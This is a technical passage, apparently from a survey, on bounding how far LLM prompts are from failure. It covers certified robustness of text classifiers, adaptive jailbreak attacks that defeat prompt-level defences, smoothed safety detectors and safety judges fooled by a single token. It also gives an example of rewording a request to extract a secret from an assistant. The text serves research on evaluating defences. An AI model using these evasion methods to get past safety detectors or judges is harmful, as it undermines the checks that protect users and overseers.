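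A failed search gives no upper bound. The diameter would be a valid one only if some point in the embedding space changed the class, and La Malfa and colleagues proved that such a point doesn't always exist. For some words in the long reviews, with smaller embeddings, the certified radius was larger than the diameter. No replacement for such a word can change the class, so its distance to failure is infinite, and recording the diameter would understate it. It is safer to report the share of failed searches separately, as the researchers do in their appendix.

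### What the proof covers and the search leaves out

Even where the search succeeded, the proof and the search looked at different sets of inputs. The proof covers every point in a continuous region, while the search considers only real words that pass its grammar filter. The resulting distances always come in this order:

certified radius ≤ nearest failing point ≤ nearest failing word ≤ nearest failing word that passes the filter ≤ nearest failing word found

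The lower and upper bounds on the distance to the nearest failing point are both valid, but they can differ for four reasons. The proof may give a lower bound well below the true distance. The nearest failing point may not correspond to any word. The nearest failing word may be ungrammatical in that position, and the search may miss the nearest grammatical one. The two published numbers don't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

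Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary in their experiments on transformers, so a weak search can't explain the gap between their bounds. For Yelp reviews, the distance to the nearest failing word was about 2 to 15 times the certified radius, depending on the model's depth. Loose proofs and failing points that lie between words can therefore produce a large gap on their own.

The lower bounds proved for La Malfa and colleagues' networks may also loosen as the embeddings get larger. On film-review sentences, the average lower bound fell from 0.278 of the diameter with 5 numbers per word to 0.002 with 100. The researchers conclude that larger embeddings make classifiers less robust and say that their search confirms this, but the search results they list are less clear. On the very short news texts, the share with a known one-word failure fell from 96.5% with 50 numbers per word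 to 89.7% with 100.

The certified radius is roughly inversely proportional to the number of words allowed to change at once. On news items with GloVe, the largest safe change to any single entry was 0.040 when one word could vary, 0.020 for two words and 0.008 for five. This is consistent with each varying word using up a similar part of the margin.

### The same results in whole words

The gap can close completely when we count replaced words. The search, again with GloVe, found a one-word replacement that changed the predicted class for 39.7% of the long reviews and 81.1% of the film-review sentences. The substitution distance of these texts is exactly 1, provided the original class is still correct after the replacement. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in a short favourable review made the classifier call it unfavourable. Another replacement changed "many" to "worst", which may well have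 changed the correct class too.

For the other texts, the lower bound in words usually stays at 1, because the certified regions are too small to contain the whole vocabulary. For a few long reviews, however, La Malfa and colleagues proved that no single-word replacement changes the class, so the distance is at least 2.

### How much a better search can lower the upper bound

Chen and colleagues' attacks on language models show how misleading a failed search can be. They tested defences on 50 harmful requests, to which an automated search could add 20 tokens. In one set of tests, the search ran against the undefended model, and the researchers then tried the resulting prompts on the defended one. In the other set, the search had full access to the defence. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B refused:

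| Defence | Search without access to the defence | Search with full access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder | 98% | 0% |
| Optimised safety prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

In the first column, every defence appears to work almost perfectly. In the second, the four defences without randomness stop almost none of the attacks, with refusal rates of at most 2% across the three models tested.

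Chen and colleagues' search did not converge reliably against random defences, even after 1,000 steps, and they suspect that the randomness only makes the search harder. They also report that their mask-based detector classifies a harmful request as safe once someone adds an instruction not to answer it.

This example is weaker evidence than it seems. If the added words are an instruction not to answer, the model will probably refuse, and the attack tests count a refusal as a success for the defence. If we still regard the request as harmful, such a prompt could cause a detector error without lowering the refusal rate in the table. The doubts about the search remain, so the true robustness could still be far below 80%.

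Because all these tests add 20 tokens, refusal rates near 0% tell us only that almost every request has a failure within 20 insertions.

### Certificates of about two substitutions

The certificates come from the masking method of the previous section and its variant with random replacement tokens. The table shows the average number of substitutions that Chen and colleagues could certify for the same 50 requests, with each token altered in 10% of the copies:

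| Model used as detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These are certified radii, so each lower bound on the distance is 1 higher. For GPT-4o with random replacement, the average lower bound is 3.02 substitutions.

These results depend on the low threshold. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius with masking over 150 combinations of prompt and detector. It was 1.64 at their threshold of 0.000046, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1. The number of samples mattered less. Using 100,000 copies per prompt instead of a million would have given the same average, and 10,000 would have given 1.39.

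### A ceiling set by meaning

A radius much larger than 2 may be impossible for a short request. A few substitutions can make the request harmless, and an accurate detector should then stop flagging it.

Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the radius of a detector that always judges the meaning correctly. For each request, they estimate K, the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to eliminate the harmful meaning. The detector's radius is then at most K − 1. Their estimates of this bound average 2.12, close to the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o.

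If the detector agreed with their judgements, the average distance would lie between 3.02 and 3.12 substitutions. This range would be very narrow, but its upper end comes from texts that are no longer harmful and count as failures only because the definition still assigns them their original class. The range doesn't measure how many edits would get a request past the detector while keeping it harmful.

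The estimates of K are also uncertain. The researchers made one estimate per request and did not measure agreement between annotators. In their example, a request needs both a harmful action and a target to be unsafe, and they count K as 2. Under their definition, removing either one should be enough to make the request no longer unsafe, so K would be 1. If they counted other requests the same way, the true ceiling is lower than 2.12.

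Some of the smoothed detectors first use a language model to repair each altered copy, and one of these has a certificate that exceeds the ceiling. With GPT-4o doing the repairs for a Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius under masking was 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the surrounding words even after the critical ones have changed. The certificate can still be correct, because it guarantees only that the detector keeps flagging the prompt. If the estimates of K are right, the detector must also flag some harmless requests.

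### Why the gap widens on longer prompts

The random noise imposes a ceiling of its own. Suppose it hides each token with probability β. It hides all K critical tokens in a share β^K of the copies, and an ideal detector flags none of these. The score is therefore at most 1 − β^K. Certifying d substitutions requires a score of at least 1 − β^d + τ, where τ is the threshold. Both conditions can hold only if:

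β^d ≥ β^K + τ

This means d must be smaller than K, so for short requests the limit is about the same as the one set by meaning. For longer requests, K can be large, but β^d must still be at least τ. With Chen and colleagues' threshold, d can't exceed 4 if the noise hides 10% of the tokens, or 7 if it hides 25%.

Each request was repeated up to five times to test the effect of length. Making the text harmless then requires changing every copy, so K grows in proportion to the number of copies. The average K for a single request is 3.12, which gives a ceiling of 5 × 3.12 − 1 = 14.60 for five copies. The table shows the average certified radii for Llama-3-8B and both ceilings. The noise ceiling is for random replacement at 25%.

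| Copies of the request | Masking, 10% | Masking, 25% | Random replacement, 25% | Ceiling from noise | Ceiling from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

With masking, the radii level off just below the limits of 4 and 7. With random replacement and five copies, the certified radius is 6.62 and the ceiling set by meaning is 14.60. About five-sixths of this gap lies between the ceiling set by the noise and the ceiling set by meaning, so a more capable detector could not close that part under the same noise. Closing it would require noise that depends on the text, or a proof that uses more information about the detector than its score.

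Prompts that repeat a request are artificial. A long natural prompt may state its harmful purpose only once, and then its upper bound would stay near 2 however long the text is.

### Do the attacks and certificates concern the same system?

The first section pointed out that Chen and colleagues' attack results and certificates describe different failure sets. The researchers themselves warn that the two are "not directly comparable", and they differ in other ways too:

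| | Attack tests | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| System | language model, with or without a defence | smoothed safety detector |
| Use of noise | the model answers one altered copy | the score averages over all possible copies |
| Edits | 20 added tokens | substitutions, anywhere or in a padded region |
| Failure | the response contains none of ten refusal phrases | the score falls below 0.000046 |
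| Result | share of requests refused | average number of substitutions |

The attack tests also count a harmless or meaningless response as a failure if it contains none of the ten phrases.

The certificate for the padded region is the closest match. Chen and colleagues leave the first ten tokens of the request unaltered, add 20 copies of a padding string, and apply the noise to everything after the tenth token. The average radius of 6.41 substitutions corresponds to a lower bound of 7.41. If the attacks had targeted this detector, the two bounds would be about 7 and 20.

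Even this lower bound depends heavily on the choice of noise. With masking, the radius rises from 3.87 when the noise hides 10% of the tokens to 12.35 at 50%. At 100% it is infinite, because the detector receives only the first ten tokens, which an attacker can't change. That detector would keep flagging a request after someone added words that made it harmless.

If a service puts the smoothed detector in front of a language model and blocks every prompt the detector flags, it can produce a harmful answer only when the detector misses the prompt. The detector's lower bound therefore also holds for the whole service, assuming the service uses the true score and not a rough estimate. The attack results do not carry over in the same way, because the detector may still block a prompt that defeats the language model.

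To find a matching upper bound, an attacker would have to lower the detector's score below 0.000046. Confirming a score that low takes about 100,000 altered copies of a single prompt, as it did for the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. The upper bound would then be statistical too, and each step of a search could take a lot of computation.

### Estimating how common failures are

When neither bound is informative, researchers can sample nearby texts and estimate how many fail. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) does this with a method called RoMA, which runs a classifier on many altered inputs and records the score of the runner-up class each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a standard transformation, RoMA fits a normal curve to them and uses it to estimate how often the runner-up would win.

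They compared RoMA's estimates with the results of an exact method that divides the input region into safe and unsafe parts. On the six small networks that the exact method finished, the estimated share of safe inputs was within one percentage point of the true value. For one network, the two figures were 79.24% and 79.12%. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, and the exact method took between four minutes and an hour. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours.

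No such comparison is possible for BERT, which Levy and colleagues tested on film-review sentences. But they could check RoMA's estimate in one case by testing every possible text, since replacing a single character produces a limited number of them. RoMA estimated from a sample that the better of two BERT classifiers kept its answer on 94.44% of these texts, and testing them all gave 94.61%. The estimate was close even though RoMA assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, and these didn't.

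A share of this kind doesn't measure the distance to failure. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with one letter replaced. If the classifier fails on only one of them, it withstands 99.96% of them, but the distance to failure is 1. Sampling can easily miss such cases. Even if 500 randomly chosen variants all pass, about 20 of the 2,500 could still fail without making that result very surprising.

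### What a wide bracket costs

The wider the bracket, the less precisely we can say how much harm an attacker could do. Suppose an attacker can make an average of 0.5 edits per prompt across 100 prompts, or 50 edits in total, and can choose which prompts to edit. The attacker can make 25 prompts fail if every prompt is exactly two edits from failure, but only 10 if every prompt is five edits away.

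In general, if every prompt is at distance d and the average budget is δ edits, the attacker can make at most a share δ/d of the prompts fail. A lower bound on the distance therefore gives an upper limit on the damage. An upper bound on the distance shows how much damage is certainly possible. With a budget of 0.5:

| Bracket for every prompt | Worst case is at least | Worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|
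| 2 to 5 | 10% | 25% |
| 4 to 5 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 1 to 20 | 2.5% | 50% |

If the lower bound is 1 and the upper bound is 20, the worst case is uncertain by a factor of 20. The first improvements to the lower bound help the most. Raising it from 1 to 2 cuts the limit from 50% to 25%, while raising it from 9 to 10 cuts the limit only from 5.6% to 5%.

Real prompts differ in their distances, and a clever attacker starts with the ones that are easiest to break. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved a formula that covers this case. Their examples come from fields such as insurance, where a company might want to know how likely ruin is if its model of future claims is slightly wrong. They measure the error in a model by its transport cost, the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into another. The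 Wasserstein distance is a well-known example. If the cost is the number of edits, the worst-case failure rate is:

worst case = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + average of max(0, 1 − λ · d(x, F)) }

The average is over the original prompts, and d(x, F) is each prompt's distance to failure. The number λ acts as a price per edit. For any price, the expression in braces is a valid upper limit. If an attacker spends c edits to make a prompt fail, then c is at least d(x, F), and so:

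1 ≤ λc + max(0, 1 − λ · d(x, F))

For a prompt that doesn't fail, the right-hand side is at least 0. Averaging over all prompts gives the limit, because the average cost is at most δ. Blanchet and Murthy also proved that the lowest of these limits is the exact worst case. This remains true when distances are whole numbers, as they are with edits.

Suppose 20% of the prompts are one edit from failure, 30% are two edits away and 50% are six edits away. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker first breaks all the prompts at distance 1, which uses up 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is enough for half of the prompts at distance 2, or 15% of the total. The worst case is therefore 35%. The formula gives the same result at λ = 0.5:

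0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35

The average distance in this example is 3.8, and dividing the budget by it would give 13%, well below the true worst case. An average certified radius has the same problem. The average lower bound of about 3 for GPT-4o could mean that every prompt has a lower bound of 3, which would limit the worst case to 16.7%. It could also mean that half the prompts have a lower bound of 1 and the other half a lower bound of 5, which would raise the limit to 50%. Telling these cases apart requires the certificate for each prompt.

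The formula also gives the damage that is certainly possible if we replace each distance with its upper bound, or with infinity where the search found nothing. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests with GloVe, 39.7% of the long reviews were one word from a change of class. With an average of 0.5 word replacements per review, an attacker could therefore change the class of at least 39.7% of the reviews and at most 50%. Of the film-review sentences, 81.1% were one word away, so an attacker could use every replacement on these and change exactly 50%. This worst case is exact even though the published average bounds for the same sentences were 0.007 and 0.646 of the diameter. Both results count every change of class as a failure, including any where the new class is correct.

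Accidental edits do much less damage than this. If a random typo changed one character in half of the sentences that Levy and colleagues gave to BERT, the average would also be 0.5 edits per sentence, but only about 2.7% of the classifier's answers would change.

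## What counts as a failure when the output is free text?

A review classifier gives one answer per text, so anyone who knows the correct class can tell whether it has failed. But a chat model can answer the same prompt in many ways. To define the failure set, researchers have to choose how the model picks its words, who or what judges the reply, how likely a harmful reply must be to count as a failure, and how many replies to draw. Each choice can change the distance to failure even though the model's weights stay the same.

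### One prompt, many replies

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has exactly one reply and the definition from the first section still works. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and lowering it makes them rarer. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens.

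Softmax gives every token a positive probability, and the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Under plain sampling, every possible reply therefore has some chance of appearing, including a harmful reply to a harmless question. If the failure set contains every prompt that could produce a harmful reply, it contains almost every prompt, and the distance to failure is zero. Exceptions occur when rounding turns very small probabilities into zero or when a rule such as top-k excludes unlikely tokens.

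Greedy decoding avoids this problem but misses most harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak wording. They drew one greedy reply and 10,000 random replies per request, and an automated judge scored them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
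|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding, 98.4% of the requests are at least one edit from failure. If one harmful reply in 10,000 counts as a failure, 74.0% are at distance 0, meaning the model fails on them without any edits.

Far fewer draws can also change the verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The verdict differed between combinations for 32% of the prompts. The figure was 27.3% with another model as the judge.

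### How the threshold moves the distance

A more useful definition sets a minimum probability. Let p(x) be the probability that the reply to prompt x is harmful, given a decoding rule and a judge. For a threshold τ, the failure set is:

F = { x : p(x) ≥ τ }

The threshold is closely related to the number of replies an attacker can draw. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in N attempts is:

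1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A sample of 100 replies would contain a harmful one only 1% of the time. For 10,000 replies, the chance rises to 63%, so a tester who draws that many would still see no failure 37% of the time.

To see how this affects the distance, suppose that a prompt has a 0.0001 chance of a harmful reply as it stands. The highest chance an attacker can reach is 0.0005 with one edit, 0.01 with two, 0.2 with three and 0.6 with four. If a prompt fails when at least one harmful reply is more likely than not, the distance depends on the number of replies:

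| Replies drawn | Threshold per reply | Distance to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.000069 | 0 |

The risk grows at different rates for different models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that some models look robust in ordinary tests but become much riskier when an attacker draws many replies. In Angell and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are tied on greedy replies but ten percentage points apart after 10,000 samples.

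The effects of edits can also vary widely. Angell and colleagues found that rewrites of a request made with no intent to attack could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A single rewrite can therefore move that probability across several plausible thresholds for failure.

Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model makes it possible to estimate small probabilities of an unsafe reply with fewer samples. Each reply is weighted by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. This method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Because the result is an estimate, it can't prove that a prompt's probability of producing an unsafe reply is below a threshold.

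### What a lower bound would have to cover

To prove that the distance is greater than k, one has to show that every prompt x′ within k edits of x satisfies:

sum of P(y | x′) over all harmful replies y < τ

A proof would have to cover every nearby prompt and every possible reply to each. The 20-token prompt from the first section has 999,980 variants with one substitution, and each variant has about 10^150 possible replies of 32 tokens. A proof could handle many of these together, as interval methods do. But every token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the bounds would have to pass through the whole network again for each token of the reply. Researchers have not yet achieved a full proof for GPT-2 over a useful region, even for one next token.

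Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector that takes only the prompt as input, so their proof doesn't require a judge to evaluate the reply.

A proof about the replies themselves needs a judge that a computer can apply the same way every time. A verifier that bounds many replies at once also needs that judge written as a formula it can analyse. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so any guarantee holds only for the rule used as a substitute.

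### Replacing harm with something easier to check

The simplest substitute is the start of the reply. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common attack objective from 2023, which is to find prompts that make the model begin its reply by agreeing. If failure means that "Sure" is a more likely first word than "Sorry", the model can be treated as a classifier with a margin, and the proof methods for transformers apply in principle.

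But the start of a reply can be misleading. A model can agree to a request and then write nothing useful, or begin with a warning and then comply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) lists a reply to a question about robbing banks that first calls it a serious crime and then describes common tactics.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, have a similar problem. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. For 22% of these cases with one model and 49% with another, they proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code.

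Another substitute is to check each reply for refusal phrases, such as the ten that Chen and colleagues used. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and counts a reply as a jailbreak if it contains none of them, has at least ten characters and isn't an error message or a block by the provider. The rule takes little compute, which made it practical for about 215,000 replies.

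Matching outputs against a list of refusal phrases is easy to write as a formula, but it often misclassifies replies. It counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as a jailbreak. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed poorly with human judgement.

Lists of forbidden words have the opposite problem, because they can flag a reply that only mentions a listed word. Nazeri and colleagues asked a model for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and checked the replies for three program names. This rule flagged a reply that called such hacking illegal and then named Scapy as a tool for network-related tasks. People could disagree about whether that reply is harmful.

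### How reliable are learned judges?

Most recent studies use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these methods with human labels. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. On 400 replies, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successful. The three human annotators had an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement.

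The results were less reassuring on a set of 330 replies with no outright refusals. A method called JailbreakBench classified 85.5% of them correctly, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successful jailbreaks according to the human labels. Its accuracy was high largely because the set contained many unsuccessful replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on harder cases, using 6,642 human-labelled replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. HarmBench, a trained classifier, had agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time in Mu's first comparison, but in this study it was right as little as 45% of the time for one model and type of attack.

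These results don't necessarily conflict. Mu's first set included clear refusals, which are easy to judge, while the second study left out every reply its first judge labeled safe. The second study's set is closer to what an attack returns, because a search usually stops when a judge flags a reply. The human standards also differed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work.

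Judge errors become more serious as the number of replies grows. Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Among 10,000 replies, we would expect one real failure and ten false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected its replies with the judge that Angell and colleagues used for their 10,000 samples per request, though with a stricter cut-off. Some of the increases in their table may therefore come from false alarms.

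False alarms by the judge make upper bounds too low, but a person can catch them by reading the replies. Missed failures are worse for lower bounds, because a proof based on the judge would certify prompts that produce harmful replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a combination of three automated judges agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

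The choice of judge can leave the failure set almost empty. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models judge the same 900 replies under the same instructions. The share they classed as complying ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 replies, Llama-3.1-8B classed none as complying, yet it agreed with a stronger reference judge on 78.0% of them. Most were refusals, so it could agree often without identifying any compliant reply. If it classed no reply to any prompt as complying, every distance to failure would be infinite.

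The smaller judges often classed harmful answers presented as fiction or history as evasive. Leaving out the three smallest judges reduced the disagreement, but the highest compliance rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest across four sets of replies. People also reported more compliance than the reference judge, with a rate of 27.1% on one set compared with the judge's 16.5%.

A language model used as a judge also has a distance to failure, which can be very small. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a correct reference answer. GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark, such as a colon, as a correct answer in up to 35% of cases. Some large open models accepted the phrase "Thought process:" in 60–90% of cases. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 were much harder to fool. Retraining two smaller judges with 20,000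 examples of empty openings brought their error rates close to zero.

These judges assessed correctness, not harm, so the percentages don't apply to jailbreaks. But a proof that includes a learned judge must account for the same kind of weakness, and if it bounds many replies at once, it must also propagate its bounds through the judge's network.

### What can be proved for one fixed prompt

For a fixed prompt, researchers can calculate bounds on the probability of a harmful reply. BEAVER, from Wadhwa and colleagues, treats the possible replies as a tree. Each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching a point is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The method always examines the most likely unresolved branch next.

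Suppose a reply fails if it contains "Yes". The model starts with "No" with probability 0.80, "Yes" with probability 0.15 and something else with probability 0.05. It stops after "No" with probability 0.9 and after "Yes" with probability 0.8.

| Step | Safe | Failing | Unresolved | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the first token's probabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
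| Examine replies starting with "No" | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 to 0.28 |
| Examine replies starting with "Yes" | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the replies found to fail, and the upper bound adds the probability of all branches still unresolved. In this example, a judge that reads unfinished replies could count the whole "Yes" branch as failing at once. The bounds hold with certainty at every step, so the search can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other order of exploring the tree resolves all branches above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

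The experiments tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for insecure code, leaked email addresses and toxic text. Each test used 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to provoke failures. Replies were limited to 16 or 32 tokens and sampled at a temperature of 1. The table shows the toxicity results, as judged by a trained classifier, with bounds averaged over the prompts.

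| Model | Bounds on the chance of a toxic reply | Bounds from random sampling | Prompts proved above 10% | Prompts proved at or below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2% to 31.6% | 0.3% to 34.6% | 54 | 142 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.4% to 43.4% | 0.4% to 44.8% | 93 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.6% to 99.6% | 2.3% to 99.8% | 262 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.3% to 96.9% | 4.6% to 98.0% | 281 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.3% to 97.8% | 2.8% to 98.9% | 279 | 1 |

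The comparison method draws random replies and adds up their exact probabilities. It stops as soon as it has placed a prompt above or below 10%, which explains part of the difference. But it usually needed more computation and still left most prompts undecided.

BEAVER stopped when every unfinished reply had a probability of at most 0.001 or when it reached a limit on computation. Together, the unresolved replies still made up 22% to 39% of the total probability on average. The results are precise enough to show that many prompts have a failure rate above 10%, but far too imprecise to show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000. That would require resolving at least 99.99% of the probability, while the settings in these tests can leave up to 1% unresolved each time the method extends a reply.

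Longer replies make the problem harder because the number of branches grows with each token. Even for short replies, checking each nearby prompt separately is slow. Running prompts in parallel, Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 in under 25 minutes, or about five seconds per prompt. At that rate, checking all 999,980 variants of a 20-token prompt with one substitution would take about two months, and checking all variants with two substitutions would take about 75,000 years.

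The researchers also sampled prompts at random to make claims about a larger collection. With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in their collection on leaked addresses had more than a 10% chance of causing a leak. Like RoMA's estimates, this measures how common failures are, not how far a particular prompt is from one.

Nazeri and colleagues calculated two other kinds of bound for a fixed prompt. The first is statistical and uses the Clopper–Pearson method, as smoothing certificates do. It is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, because it holds with a chosen level of confidence. For the second, they searched the tree for harmful replies and added up the probabilities of those they found. The sum is certain to be a lower bound on the probability of harm, but this method gives no upper bound.

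In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B a dangerous question and counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The table shows the results with top-k set to 10. Each method generated only about 1,000 tokens in total, and random sampling found no harmful reply.

| Temperature | Certain lower bound | Statistical upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.76 × 10^−19 | 0.038 |
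| 0.6 | 7.77 × 10^−8 | 0.047 |
| 1.0 | 4.25 × 10^−7 | 0.052 |

At a temperature of 1, the chance of harm lies between about 1 in 2.4 million and 1 in 19, with 95% confidence, so we can't tell whether it is above or below 1 in 10,000. Getting the upper bound on that chance below 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 sampled replies, all of them harmless. Checking every one-token variant of a 20-token prompt this way would take about 37 billion replies.

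An older approach, bounded model checking, examines every state a system can reach within a fixed number of steps. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied it to text by treating each partial reply as a state. To keep the number of states manageable, they followed only the most likely tokens, for 2 to 10 steps.

One test measured how likely Mistral-7B was to continue "The player won because" with words associated with men. At each step, the search followed the fewest tokens that covered 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15. Five steps produced 255,085 states and took about 13 hours. The result, 3.65%, is exact for this reduced tree but only a lower bound for the full model, because keeping just 80% of the probability at each step would leave about a third of it after five steps.

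None of these bounds covers edits to the prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock", the probabilities differed considerably, and each new word required a separate run.

### Drawing regions around harmful examples

Another approach tries to define harm by a classifier's internal vectors instead of by the text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three safety detectors based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each detector and recorded the vector that reached its last layer. They then drew boxes around these vectors and asked whether the detector would flag every point inside.

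The last layer computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A larger sum always gives a higher score, so interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in the box. If that score is above the detector's threshold, the detector flags every point in the box.

The proof failed for all three detectors, with either one large box or several smaller ones, because every version contained points that the detector would classify as safe. A single box around all the examples had to contain such points, since the detectors already missed some of those examples. Some known harmful examples scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. The Llama detector had caught all 100 harmful examples in an earlier test, so its failures appeared only with the larger set.

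The boxes also described harm poorly. For the Llama detector, a single box drawn around 9,900 examples contained only 23% of the 100 held-out harmful examples. Several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%, but included more harmless examples.

Kezins and colleagues also modelled the harmful vectors as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. They calculated that the detectors would flag 90% of this mixture for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the detector then flagged more harmless text. These percentages are averages over the fitted mixture, so they don't rule out failures within it.

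The unsafe points in the boxes give no upper bound on the distance to failure. Each point is a single vector that stands for a whole prompt. The researchers had no way to turn it back into text, and there may be no prompt that produces it. A successful proof wouldn't have given a lower bound on edits either, because it would cover only the last layer. A lower bound would also require proving that every nearby prompt produces a vector inside the certified box, which means computing bounds through the rest of the transformer.

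## Does edit distance measure how hard a jailbreak is?

Edit distance counts how much a text changes, but an attacker cares about how much work it takes to find a prompt that succeeds, and the two can be very different.

Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant never to reveal its pancake recipe, and the assistant refuses the request "Give me the pancake recipe". Treat each word as one token from a vocabulary of 50,000. Suppose also that no single edit gets the recipe out of the assistant, but that these three prompts do:

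| Prompt | Edits from the refused request | How an attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The request with two words replaced by unrelated ones | 2 | up to 289 days of brute force at 1,000 texts per second |
| "Which steps turn flour, milk and eggs into breakfast?" | 9 | a minute's thought |
| The request pasted below a 2,000-word article | 2,000 | copying and pasting |

The distance to failure is 2. Suppose the company retrains the assistant and proves that it withstands every prompt within eight edits of the request. The lower bound rises to 9, and the breakfast prompt gives an upper bound of 9, so the distance is now exactly 9. The certified radius of 8 is about four times the average of 2 substitutions that Chen and colleagues achieved for their best detector. But anyone who types the breakfast prompt still gets the recipe as easily as before.

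Both bounds are correct, but the upper bound shows only that a failing prompt exists, and the proof of the lower bound covers a vast number of texts that no attacker needs, most of them meaningless.

### There may be no starting prompt

An attack on a film review or image classifier starts from an existing input, and the correct answer depends on what that input contains. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct answer changes too. Researchers therefore limited image attacks to small pixel changes, as a rough way of keeping the picture the same. Someone attacking a chat model has no original text to preserve, because a harmful answer should never appear, whatever the prompt.

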